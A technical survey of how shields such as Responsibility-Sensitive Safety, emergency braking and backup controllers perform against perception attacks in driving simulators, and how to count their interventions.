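Researchers often build shields from a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it.

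For a car following another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r·ρ is the distance the rear car covers at its speed v_r during the response time ρ, before it starts to brake.
- ½·a·ρ² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at the rate a during that time.
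- (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes only at b_min, the gentlest braking the rule allows.
- v_f² / (2·b_max) is the front car's stopping distance from its speed v_f, if it brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at 10 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.13 − 6.25, or about 59 metres.

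When the gap falls below this value, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time it may still accelerate, up to the assumed limit. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped. The shield repeats the check for every nearby road user and applies the strictest limit.

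A similar formula gives a minimum sideways distance. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of the two distances became too short last. A car drifting towards another in the next lane must stop drifting, and a car catching up with the one ahead must brake.

### What the guarantee assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always makes the proper response will not run into the car ahead. The car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too short, the response either restores it or stops the car before a collision.

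The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max, and that the rear car can always brake at b_min, which may be impossible on ice. It also assumes that the shield knows the true gap and both speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors separately, by proposing that at least two independent systems detect each object. An attack that gives the shield a false gap or speed breaks an assumption of the proof, so the guarantee no longer applies.

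The settings are a compromise between safety and usefulness. If b_max were infinite, the rule would treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would rise to 65 metres. The default settings in CARLA's source file *RssCheck.cpp* include a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s². With these values, the formula requires about 85 metres at the same two speeds. RSS shields in two studies can therefore brake at very different moments if their settings differ.

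### Emergency braking, command limits and backup controllers

Automatic emergency braking usually relies on time to collision instead of a worst-case gap. Chen and colleagues used three thresholds that depend on the car's own speed v. The last column of the table gives the gap at which a car travelling at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s would reach each threshold.

| Braking force | Time to collision below | Threshold at 20 m/s | Gap in the example |
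|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | v / 3.8 | 5.3 s | 53 m |
| 95% | v / 5.8 | 3.4 s | 34 m |
| 100% | v / 9.8 | 2.0 s | 20 m |

At a gap of 55 metres, the RSS shield in the example would brake, while emergency braking would not act until the gap had shrunk by about 2 metres more. The difference is much larger when both cars travel at the same speed. The closing speed is then zero, which makes the time to collision infinite, so emergency braking does nothing even at a gap of 5 metres. With both cars at 20 m/s, the example's RSS settings require a 40-metre gap, because the front car might brake at any moment.

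The limit on commanded acceleration in the same study takes only the command as input, so an attack on the camera can't give it false information about the road. But the limit can restrict useful braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 57 metres to stop at the maximum allowed braking of 3.5 m/s², which is one reason to let emergency braking bypass the check.

Another approach is to switch to a simpler controller when the vehicle approaches an unsafe state. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe a design called Simplex, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a basic one that engineers can prove safe.

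Perception Simplex, an earlier version for driving, uses a separate lidar-based obstacle detector as a backup. The detector contains no neural network and provably finds any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. This guarantee is used to derive a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the driving model misses such an obstacle, the backup brings the car to a full stop. The backup checks only whether an obstacle is there, not what it is, and stopping is its only response.

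### How CARLA runs RSS

CARLA uses an open-source RSS library from Intel. According to CARLA's *RSS* documentation, the integration has two parts. RssSensor checks the car against the road users around it and calculates the proper response. RssRestrictor changes the throttle, brake and steering commands to match that response, but only if the tester's program calls it. Without RssRestrictor, the integration works only as a warning system and does not shield the car.

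At every step, RssSensor reads the exact positions and speeds of vehicles and pedestrians from CARLA's own list, not from the agent's cameras. The simulator also supplies the true state of the traffic lights. A patch or an image perturbation can't change any of this data, so CARLA's RSS shield has perfect independent input unless the tester replaces that input.

A real car has to get its list of objects from perception software, which may be the same camera model that the attack misleads. The library's documentation, *ad rss lib*, leaves the conversion of sensor data into this list to the developer who installs the library.

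CARLA's version is also weaker than the theory in some respects. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* lists five RSS rules and marks two as not yet implemented: taking care where visibility is limited, and swerving to avoid a crash when this would not cause another. RssRestrictor responds to sideways danger simply by steering back towards the direction of the lane. The car's deceleration depends on its mass and brakes, so it may be less than the rule requires. RssSensor also skips a check if the previous one is still running. A tester who needs a check at every step should therefore use synchronous mode and look for skipped checks in the log.

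### True or attacked positions

Suppose the true gap in the RSS example is 55 metres, the required gap is 59 metres, and an attack adds 10 metres to the perceived gap. A shield that reads true positions from the simulator compares 55 with 59 and brakes. A shield that uses the perceived gap compares 65 with 59 and does nothing. Whether the shield responds to the danger in a test therefore depends on which gap it uses, even when the attack, the rule and the road are the same.

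If the error stays at 10 metres and neither car changes speed, the shield acts one second late, when the true gap is 49 metres instead of 59. Whether this delay causes a crash depends on what the cars do next. Suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment. If the rear car responds after half a second and brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s. If it instead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 20 metres behind the front car.

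With CARLA's default settings, the same error wouldn't stop the shield from braking, because the shield requires a gap of 85 metres and the perceived gap is only 65. An error in the front car's speed can also stop the shield from acting, even when the perceived gap is correct. If the attack makes the front car appear to travel at 15 m/s instead of 10, the required gap in the example falls to 51 metres, and the shield accepts a gap of 55. If perception misses the front car, the shield has no gap to check.

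Emergency braking is just as sensitive to its input. Chen and colleagues added 10 metres to the perceived gap when the car ahead was less than 80 metres away, 15 metres when it was within 25 metres and 38 metres when it was within 20 metres. Suppose a car travelling at 16 m/s is 5 metres behind one travelling at 13 m/s. The true time to collision is 1.7 seconds, which triggers 95% braking. With 38 metres added to the gap, the calculated time is 14 seconds and emergency braking does not activate.

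Emergency braking can be tested with independent data or with attacked data, and both versions of the test correspond to real cars. According to Chen and colleagues, emergency braking in some models may use predictions from the same neural network as the driver-assistance system, while other models may have a separate sensor for it. Some vehicles switch off emergency braking while driver assistance is active. With emergency braking as the only safety layer against the distance attack, it prevented every accident when it used independent data, but only about a fifth when it used attacked data.

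Using true positions from the simulator can make a safety layer look better even without an attack. *AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a program that supervises a driving model in CARLA by checking its planned paths and looking for alternatives when it rejects them. With the program's own object detection, the car completed 83.4% of routes successfully. When the simulator's true data replaced that detection, the figure rose to 90.3%, and collisions fell from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. A test with true positions therefore measures the rule with perfect sensing, which no real sensor can provide.

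Attacked data can also reach a shield that has its own sensor. Bansal and colleagues propose letting the lidar-based safety layer use the driving model's lane detection to help it judge which obstacles matter. They argue that this preserves the safety guarantee under certain conditions, partly because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. But their analysis concerns faults that spread from one software component to another. A patch that shifts the detected lane could make an obstacle in the car's path appear to be outside it, even though the lidar measured the obstacle's position correctly.

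### Override or arbitration

Once a shield detects danger, it has to change what the car does. With a hard override, the shield's command replaces all others, as emergency braking did in Chen and colleagues' simulations. The car then brakes whenever the rule requires it, but it also brakes for every false alarm. Emergency braking can also interrupt a driver who is steering back into the lane.

Bansal and colleagues use a softer version. When a plan would break a limit, their safety layer first sends that limit to the driving model, which plans again. The car follows the new plan if it is safe; otherwise, the safety layer overrides it. This avoids some unnecessary full stops.

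Under arbitration, the shield's command is only one proposal among several. In one comparison in *AutoAgent0*, an RSS shield supervised the driving model SparseDriveV2. The shield's braking plan replaced the model's plan only if it passed a separate check and scored higher under a version of the PDM score. In one run, animals crossed the road and the shield requested braking, but the model's plan to keep driving scored higher, so the car followed it. The shield braked later, but too late to prevent collisions.

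The scoring formula suggests a likely reason. It has a term for staying in lane where the PDM score has one for comfort. If the software forecasts no collision, a plan to keep driving can score 1, while a plan to stop may lose all its progress points and score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so the software keeps driving. If it forecasts a collision, the plan to keep driving scores zero and the software brakes.

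The RSS request therefore has an effect mainly when the scoring software has already detected the danger. This defeats much of the purpose of RSS, which requires a gap large enough for events outside the forecast, such as sudden braking by the car ahead.

Arbitration did not always have this result. In another run, with a pedestrian in the lane, the car with the RSS shield finished without a collision. Over 160 routes, adding the shield raised the average driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, so at least 13 routes that SparseDriveV2 completed successfully on its own failed with the shield. Each route had only one run, so some of these changes may be chance. The comparison didn't include a version in which RSS could override the model, so it can't separate the effect of the RSS rule from that of arbitration.

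*AutoAgent0*'s own check can block a plan outright. In the encounter with the animals, it kept the car stopped until they had crossed. A stricter check isn't always better. In a test on 34 routes, the strictest setting eliminated collisions but caused 12 routes to time out, compared with 2 at the normal setting.

None of these runs involved an attack, but arbitration could add a weakness during one. Suppose an RSS shield measures the correct gap with lidar and requests braking, while the scoring software uses the attacked camera. The software could predict a clear road, give the dangerous plan a high score and discard the braking request. The shield's independent input can protect the car only if the component that makes the final choice also uses it.

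### Which harms each safety layer covers

| Safety layer | What it is designed to prevent | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| RSS distance and priority rules | Running into the car ahead, cutting in dangerously, failing to give way | Leaving the lane with nobody nearby, running a red light at an empty junction, taking the wrong route |
| Emergency braking by time to collision | Running into something ahead | Sideways collisions, leaving the lane, red lights, wrong route |
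| Limits on commanded acceleration | Sudden, extreme acceleration or braking | Any harm that ordinary commands can cause |
| Lidar check with a full stop | Hitting obstacles that the detector is guaranteed to find | Low obstacles beyond that guarantee, leaving the lane, red lights, wrong route |

These limits apply even with perfect input. If an attack pushes the car across the centre line of an empty road, the basic RSS rules don't require it to return, because they concern distances between road users. CARLA's integration has a separate setting for road boundaries, so a study of lane attacks should report that setting. A braking layer may still prevent a lane departure if it happens to stop the car first.

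RSS has a less obvious gap at red lights, which only give other routes priority. A car facing a red light must be able to stop before it enters the path of a car with a green light. If no other road user is near the junction, the rule requires nothing. An attack that makes the model mistake red for green could therefore send the car through an empty junction without triggering the RSS shield, even though CARLA would record a violation.

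RSS can also permit a collision. If a pedestrian facing a red light steps off the kerb when the car is already too close to stop, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not hold the car responsible. CARLA would still log the collision, which would count as residual harm in an attacked run. The share of time a car obeys RSS therefore cannot replace a count of collisions.

No safety layer in the table checks whether the car is heading for its destination. If an attack makes the car turn left instead of right, the car can still keep safe distances on the wrong road. RssSensor keeps its own route, but it may choose a branch at random when it extends that route past a fork. The tester should supply route targets so that the shield checks the road the agent is meant to take.

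## Crash rates under attack with safety layers on and off

A tester can measure how much harm a safety layer prevents by running the same attack with the layer on and off. Few studies do both. Chen and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They tested openpilot with three safety layers around it switched on and off, and also varied the data that emergency braking used.

### The openpilot experiment

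Chen and colleagues ran openpilot in the MetaDrive simulator on a dry highway in clear daylight. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph (80 km/h) in six scenarios. In the first four, the car ahead held its speed, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the fifth, another car cut in from the next lane, and in the sixth, the nearer of two cars ahead moved out of the lane.

The researchers simulated the effects of patches by injecting errors into the perception model's output. One error made the car ahead seem further away, and another bent the planned path while the attacked car crossed the place where a road patch would lie. A mixed attack combined the two.

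The simulation also includes a driver, who brakes after a collision warning or unexpected acceleration and steers back to the middle of the lane when the car gets too close to a lane line. The driver always reacts 2.5 seconds after the cue.

The table gives the share of runs that ended in an accident, meaning a collision with the car ahead or a car alongside, or a lane departure. Each figure comes from 120 runs, except one that seems to come from 110. Without an attack, openpilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs.

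| Safety layers | Falsified distance | Falsified curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driver | 60.0% | 51.7% | 30.8% |
| Driver and command check | 55.0% | 54.2% | 61.7% |
| Driver, check and braking on attacked data | 49.2% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Driver, check and braking on independent data | 0% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Braking alone, on attacked data | 80.8% | 60.0% | 74.2% |
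| Braking alone, on independent data | 0% | 59.2% | 58.3% |

(The study's entry for forward collisions with only the driver, under falsified distance, is 51.17%. This looks like a misprint for 59.17%, because the row otherwise doesn't add up to 100%. The 60% above comes from the stated prevention rate.)

When the attack falsified distance, emergency braking alone prevented every accident if it used independent data, but only 23 of 120 if it used the attacked data. With attacked data, forward collisions, which emergency braking is designed to prevent, fell only from 99 to 97. Lane departures and side collisions fell from 21 to none, probably because a slower car copes better with bends and with cars cutting in.

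When the attack falsified curvature, accidents still occurred in 71 runs with braking based on independent data and 72 with braking based on attacked data. The results were similar because this attack did not change the distance to the car ahead. Braking prevented some accidents only because the car was also accelerating towards the one in front, which activated the brakes before the car left its lane, so braking would probably have prevented none on an empty road.

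Drivers who reacted faster generally prevented more accidents. Under falsified curvature, the driver alone prevented 77.5% of accidents with a reaction time of 1 second, 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. A 3-second driver did slightly better than a 2.5-second one, by five runs, which gives some idea of how much these figures vary by chance.

The researchers also tested a road with 75% less friction, comparable to ice. Under falsified curvature, the driver, the check and emergency braking that used attacked data together prevented only 18.3% of accidents, down from 47.3% on a dry road. They did not repeat this test with independent data, so the perfect result for emergency braking with such data was shown only on a dry road.

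The last safety layer tested was a learned backup controller that took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. It received sensor data that the attack had not affected. When the attack falsified distance, the backup cut forward collisions from 82.5% to 1.7% of runs, but lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. Two thirds of the runs still ended in an accident, so counting only forward collisions would make the backup look almost perfect when it was not.

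### Did emergency braking get in the driver's way?

Adding safety layers reduced protection against the mixed attack. The driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, while the driver, the command check and emergency braking together prevented only 50 to 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which has the highest priority and so overrides the driver, even though it is worse than a driver at keeping the car in its lane.

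The paper's results don't fit this explanation well. Prevention had already fallen to 38.3% with only the command check added to the driver, and adding emergency braking then raised it by 12 to 13 percentage points.

| Safety layers, mixed attack | Forward collisions | Lane departures and side collisions | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Driver | 8.3% | 22.5% | 69.2% |
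| Driver and check | 7.5% | 54.2% | 38.3% |
| Driver, check and braking on attacked data | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Driver, check and braking on independent data | 0% | 48.3% | 51.7% |

With the check added, lane departures and side collisions rose from 27 runs to 65, while forward collisions hardly changed. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the 120 runs are ten repeats of twelve settings, so a different outcome in four settings would be enough to produce it. The 69.2% for the driver alone looks reliable, because reruns with reaction times of 1 to 2 seconds gave 68 to 71%.

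Why the check made the result so much worse is unclear. It limits acceleration and braking, and may also have limited the simulated driver's braking to 3.5 m/s², which would leave the car going faster when its path began to bend. But the driver's braking matters at least as much under falsified distance, where the check slightly improved the result, from 40% prevented to 45%. A software fault or a mistake in the published table could also explain the result.

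Emergency braking may still have cancelled some useful steering. With the check on and emergency braking using attacked data, the driver steered in 72.5% of runs, and 50 runs ended in a lane departure or side collision. When braking used independent data instead, it activated more often, the driver steered in only 12.5% of runs, and 58 runs ended in a lane departure or side collision. This increase fits the researchers' explanation, but it is small. When only the curvature data was falsified, adding braking based on independent data cut the driver's steering from 41% of runs to 14%, but accidents became slightly less common.

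The three layers can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations, but the study covers only five of them with independent braking data. The missing ones are the check alone, the check with braking, and the driver with braking. The last would be the most useful to run, because prevention should fall well below 69% if braking is to blame and stay near 69% or rise if the check is.

Two further changes would show how the conflict arises:

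- Emergency braking could control only the throttle and brake, leaving the steering to the driver. If accidents then fell, the lost steering was the problem.
- The check could limit only openpilot's commands in one set of runs, and the driver's as well in another. This would test whether weaker driver braking explains the 38.3%.

Every version should use the same random seeds, so that the tester can compare each run directly with its counterpart.

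### Crashes despite independent braking

Emergency braking with independent data performed much worse in a similar study. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an older version of openpilot in CARLA with the same three kinds of safety layer. The attacks altered the camera images during the drive, so the errors came from the perception model itself. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a forward collision.

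| Safety layers | Strongest attack | Adapted general-purpose attack | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53.4% | 0.7% |
| Driver and check | 82.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver, check and braking on the attacked camera | 82.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver, check and braking on an independent camera | 48.7% | 0% | 0% |

Emergency braking that used the attacked camera made no difference. With an independent camera, the brakes activated in every run under attack, but nearly half still ended in a crash. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack changed the car's motion so gradually that the brakes acted too late.

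This is hard to reconcile with their braking thresholds. In one scenario, the car travels at 60 mph behind another at 50 mph, a closing speed of 4.5 m/s. With correct distances, the brakes should come on more than 30 metres away, and hard braking would match the speeds after the gap had shrunk by only about 2 metres. The second camera may have estimated distances poorly although it was not attacked, or the brakes may have released too early. If the independent data in MetaDrive were the simulator's exact distances, that could explain much of the difference between 0% and 48.7%.

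The results also depend on the attack. The driver and the check together prevented all 534 crashes that the general-purpose attack would have caused, but only 174 of the 1,000 from the strongest attack. The simulated driver brakes when it notices a disturbance in the camera display, and the strongest attack was usually too faint to notice. With a more sensitive driver, the crash rate fell to 20.4%, and at the most sensitive setting it fell to zero. A prevention rate therefore applies only to one set of layers under one attack, and a tester can easily make a layer look good by choosing a weak or conspicuous attack.

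### Emergency braking on a real car

Simulated emergency braking acts whenever its formula requires it, but a production system may brake much less readily. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and left the car's own emergency braking on. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a dead-end road and drove past at about 45 km/h. To reproduce the effect of a patch on the road, they injected errors recorded in simulation into the lane-detection model's output.

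The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five with its side, and in none of the ten benign runs. Emergency braking never activated. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 metres from the boxes. Even if full braking at 8 m/s² had begun at that moment, the car would have hit them at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

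The lane departure warning did not activate because it relied on the lane detection that the attack had corrupted. According to the car's manual, which Sato and colleagues cite, emergency braking activates only when a collision is extremely likely. This reduces false alarms but leaves little time to stop.

Ten collisions out of ten is a strong result for this set-up, but it may not apply to more solid obstacles. Cardboard reflects radar much less than a car or a crash barrier does, so the system might have reacted earlier to a real hazard. The car was also moving sideways into the boxes, whereas emergency braking mainly covers the path ahead. Chen and colleagues found in simulation that emergency braking was also weak against steering errors, though their system still prevented about 40% of accidents because there was a car in front.

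### Attacks on the safety layer's own sensor

Independent input protects a safety layer only if the attacker doesn't tamper with that input too. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested rule-based emergency braking and cruise control by feeding them false lidar detections directly. They injected the errors after object detection, much as Chen and colleagues did for the camera.

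When the car ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision, compared with none in benign highway runs. When the car reappeared, the safety controller treated it as newly detected, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A fallback rule that slowed the car when detections became unstable reduced collisions to 9.4%. The same layer also triggered emergency braking for a phantom obstacle in 41.8% of highway runs. None of these runs ended in a collision with the phantom, but a car following behind might not have stopped in time.

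A second safeguard required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car braked hard, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. But the same rule also delays braking for a real obstacle that has just come into view. With all the safeguards on, collisions across the scenarios fell by 68.9%.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution. Emergency braking was set to act below a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. It acted in 6.1% of the benign runs, even though the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds. This is possible only if the perceived time to collision sometimes fell well below the true one. The study also has no condition with emergency braking off, so it measures how an attack and the safeguards change the braking layer's performance, but not how many collisions the layer prevents.

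### Newer tests with end-to-end models

Recent studies have compared end-to-end models with and without rule-based safety layers, but mostly without an attack. Bansal and colleagues tested their lidar-based backup in CARLA with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model. To simulate the model failing to see an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without the backup and in none with it.

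The car also finished none of those ten routes, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. When they moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, the basic backup still braked the car to a standstill, although the model alone would have passed safely. A version of the backup that also used the model's lane detection released the throttle without braking, and the car got past.

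This is a clean comparison because the wrong commands are identical with and without the backup. It is also an easy case because there was no other traffic, the obstacle didn't move, and the researchers assumed that the lidar worked and the lane detection was correct. An attack could violate either assumption, and the test doesn't show what would happen then.

In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added rule-based emergency braking to a vision-language-action model. Without an attack, the number of scenes with at-fault collisions fell from 34 to 11 out of 150. If the braking uses the same cameras as the model, a patch could affect both, so the benefit under attack might be much smaller.

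Research on end-to-end agents in CARLA lacks a test of the same agent under camera attack with its safety layer on and off. Sahu and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agents with and without a safety controller were two different programs.

### A language-model planner with an emergency brake

*DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Llama 3.2 11B, to plan manoeuvres at a junction without traffic lights in CARLA. A rule-based monitor checked each proposed manoeuvre for likely collisions. If the monitor flagged a manoeuvre as unsafe, an emergency brake overrode the planner.

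Two simulated attacks falsified the planner's information about its surroundings. One added a ghost obstacle to the light-traffic scenario, and the other made a real car in the congested scenario appear to drive more aggressively than it did. Each scenario had 15 runs.

| Scenario | Runs with an unsafe manoeuvre flagged | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Light traffic, ghost obstacle | 13 | 1 |
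| Congested | 3 | 1 |
| Congested, spoofed trajectory | 9 | 3 |

The attacks clearly changed what the planner proposed. With the ghost obstacle, it often braked or swerved suddenly, although the camera image showed nothing there. Their effect on collisions is much less certain. If the spoofed trajectory had no effect, a split at least as uneven as three collisions to one would occur by chance about 60% of the time. Three other outcomes counted for the spoofing scenario were timeouts, in which the car waited too long for a safe gap.

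Srinivasan and colleagues kept the monitor and the brake active in all 90 runs, so there is no condition without the safety layer to compare with. Of the possible collisions the monitor flagged, 12 of 13 with the ghost obstacle and 6 of 9 with the spoofed trajectory did not happen, but many of those manoeuvres might have ended harmlessly without the brake. The researchers judged from manually inspecting near misses that the brake had prevented collisions.

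The brake was also poorly suited to one of the attacks. If the planner stops suddenly for a ghost obstacle and the monitor flags the stop as unsafe, the override is another hard stop, so it can't prevent the needless braking that the attack caused. A run with the brake off would show how often the brake helped, made no difference or made things worse.

### When the defence is itself a language model

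*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence for cars that send each other descriptions of the road in ordinary language. The attacks changed these messages or delivered old ones. The defence used language models to look for harmful content in the messages, compare them with images from the car's own cameras and check whether the senders agreed with each other. It discarded messages from senders it rated as untrustworthy.

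This defense filters the driving model's input and can't block a dangerous command, so it isn't a safety layer by this report's definition. However, the study compares benign, attacked and defended runs in the same 32 CARLA scenarios, which *DURA-CPS* does not. The last column of the table adds up the study's figures for collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed parts of the scene.

| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions |
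|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with messages | 55.9 | 72.1% | 1.03 |
| Benign, without messages | 34.7 | 55.7% | 2.44 |
| False messages | 30.3 | 42.6% | 1.41 |
| False messages, with defence | 51.3 | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Old messages | 42.3 | 58.1% | 1.70 |
| Old messages, with defence | 46.3 | 57.3% | 1.27 |

The defence recovered 82% of the driving score lost to false messages but removed only about a third of the additional collisions. Much of the recovered score came from cars getting further along their routes. Driving further gives a car more opportunities to crash, so if the collision figures are counts per route, the reduction per kilometre was larger than a third.

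Against old messages, total collisions fell by a quarter, but collisions with vehicles rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.62, possibly by chance.

The driving score is also misleading for cars that received false messages. They scored lower than cars that received no messages but had far fewer collisions. Judged by score alone, a car under attack would do better to ignore all messages, even though it would then collide more often.

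The defence depends heavily on the model it uses. Gao and colleagues measured how well it identified malicious senders using the F1 score, which penalises both missed attackers and false accusations. Against false messages sent under several forged identities, GPT-4.1 scored 67.3% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini only 14.5%. GPT-4.1 took almost a second for each check, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel nearly 10 metres. The CARLA simulation paused during each check, so this delay did not affect the collision figures.

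The main results include no benign run with the defence on, so they don't measure how often it rejects honest messages or how that affects the driving. The defence also has to read the attacker's text. The attacks in these tests targeted the driving agents, and messages designed to mislead the defence as well might get past it more often.

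## Counting interventions and the harm they cause

Needless braking by a safety layer usually doesn't change the crash rate, but it can injure passengers, cause a crash behind the car or leave the car blocking the road. Testers therefore also count interventions, and the count depends heavily on the unit they choose.

### One braking event, five counts

Suppose a car drives a 500-metre route in 60 seconds, and the tester logs 20 steps a second. After 24 seconds, the safety layer brakes for two seconds. The log then has 40 consecutive rows in which the driving model outputs a command to hold a constant speed and the layer applies −4 m/s² instead.

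| Count | Result | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Control steps overridden | 40 of 1,200 (3.3%) | Logging at 10 Hz would halve the number of steps |
| Separate episodes | 1 | One step without braking in the middle would make it 2 |
| Runs with any intervention | 1 of 1 | Fifty episodes in the same run would give the same result |
| Episodes per kilometre | 2 | If the car had stopped for good after 100 metres, it would be 10 |
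| Size of the correction | 4 m/s² for 2 seconds, which takes off 8 m/s | It doesn't show how often the layer acts |

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of states the shielded system reaches in which the controller's proposed command lies outside the set the shield allows. Each step counts separately, so a shield that holds a car still for a minute while the model keeps outputting throttle commands adds 1,200 intervention steps at 20 Hz, even though the car stopped only once.

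Counting episodes avoids this problem, but the tester needs a rule for when an episode ends. In the lidar tests by Ganiuly and colleagues, braking oscillated in 52.4% of runs when detections came and went between frames. They define oscillation as repeated switches between speeding up and slowing down within 1.5 seconds. If an episode ends whenever the brake releases, each oscillation counts as several episodes. Merging interventions less than, say, two seconds apart would count it as one.

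The size of the correction matters as well as the number of steps, because a gentler intervention takes longer. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a shield with automatic emergency braking among simulated pedestrians, and shows a case in which the shield acted earlier and slowed the car more gently. Stopping from 10 m/s takes five seconds (100 steps) at 2 m/s² but 1.25 seconds (25 steps) at 8 m/s², so the step count alone makes the gentler stop look four times worse.

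### What a high count can mean

A high count may mean that the attack is strong, that the layer is set to act early, or that it reacts to dangers that don't exist. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe* treats a high rate as a sign that shield and controller disagree, but the rate doesn't show which of them is wrong. Benign runs help identify an oversensitive layer, because it will often act in those too. A low count doesn't prove safety, since an attack that hides an obstacle from both the model and the layer prevents the intervention. Layers also affect each other's counts. In the openpilot tests, the simulated driver steered much less often once emergency braking had independent data.

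An older comparison without attacks shows that more interventions do not always mean fewer crashes. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran a simple car-following program through 15,000 half-minute drives in deliberately aggressive motorway traffic. One safeguard braked whenever the gap fell below the RSS distance. The other was also limited to gaps below that distance, but it first simulated what the driving program would do next and intervened only if another action looked clearly safer.

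The RSS safeguard braked hard 92.6 times per 1,000 km and the adaptive safeguard 58.3 times. Their collision rates were 8.5 and 7.5 per 1,000 km, respectively. The difference in braking is large, but the collision rates come from 61 and 54 crashes, and two equally safe systems would show a gap at least this large more than half the time. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the adaptive safeguard brakes less with no visible loss of safety than the claim that it is safer.

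These rates also depend on the traffic. When Cao and colleagues reweighted the results to match ordinary driving, the collision rates fell roughly a thousandfold, to 8.0 and 4.8 per million kilometres.

This comparison counts only braking at 2.3 m/s² or more as an intervention. The choice of what to count had a bigger effect when the safeguards could also change lanes. The adaptive safeguard braked hard 3.9 times per 1,000 km, compared with 95.5 for a different worst-case safeguard, a 96% reduction. But it often changed lanes instead, and when lane changes were also counted, interventions fell by only 47%, from 96.3 to 51.0 per 1,000 km.

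### Needed, needless, missed and too late

Repeating an attacked run with the safety layer off also shows what a single intervention achieved.

| Layer acted? | Harm with the layer | Harm without it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Needed |
| Yes | No | No | Needless |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Too late, or too weak |
| Yes | Yes | No | Needless, and the cause of the harm |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed |

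A harm counts as missed only if the layer is meant to prevent it. Emergency braking doesn't "miss" a red light.

If the layer acts several times in one run, repeating the whole run without it classifies only the first intervention, because after that the car is in a different place in each run. To classify a later intervention, the tester has to reproduce the run up to the moment the layer acts and then switch the layer off. Each test also needs repeating because the simulator varies randomly. If the car crashes in three of ten repeats, the layer removed roughly a 30% risk of a crash, which the labels "needed" and "needless" don't describe well.

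Waymo has applied the same idea to takeovers by its test drivers. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it simulates the seconds after each takeover to see whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not stepped in. A companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), notes that the method is limited by the need to know how other people would have reacted. In CARLA the other cars follow programmed rules, so the accuracy of the classification depends on how realistic those rules are.

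A repeat may also avoid a crash only by luck. If the car passes a pedestrian with 20 centimetres to spare, most people would want the brakes to come on. RSS keeps a gap for sudden braking that usually doesn't happen, so most of its interventions will look needless by this test. Recording the smallest distance and time to collision in the repeat helps separate near misses from false alarms.

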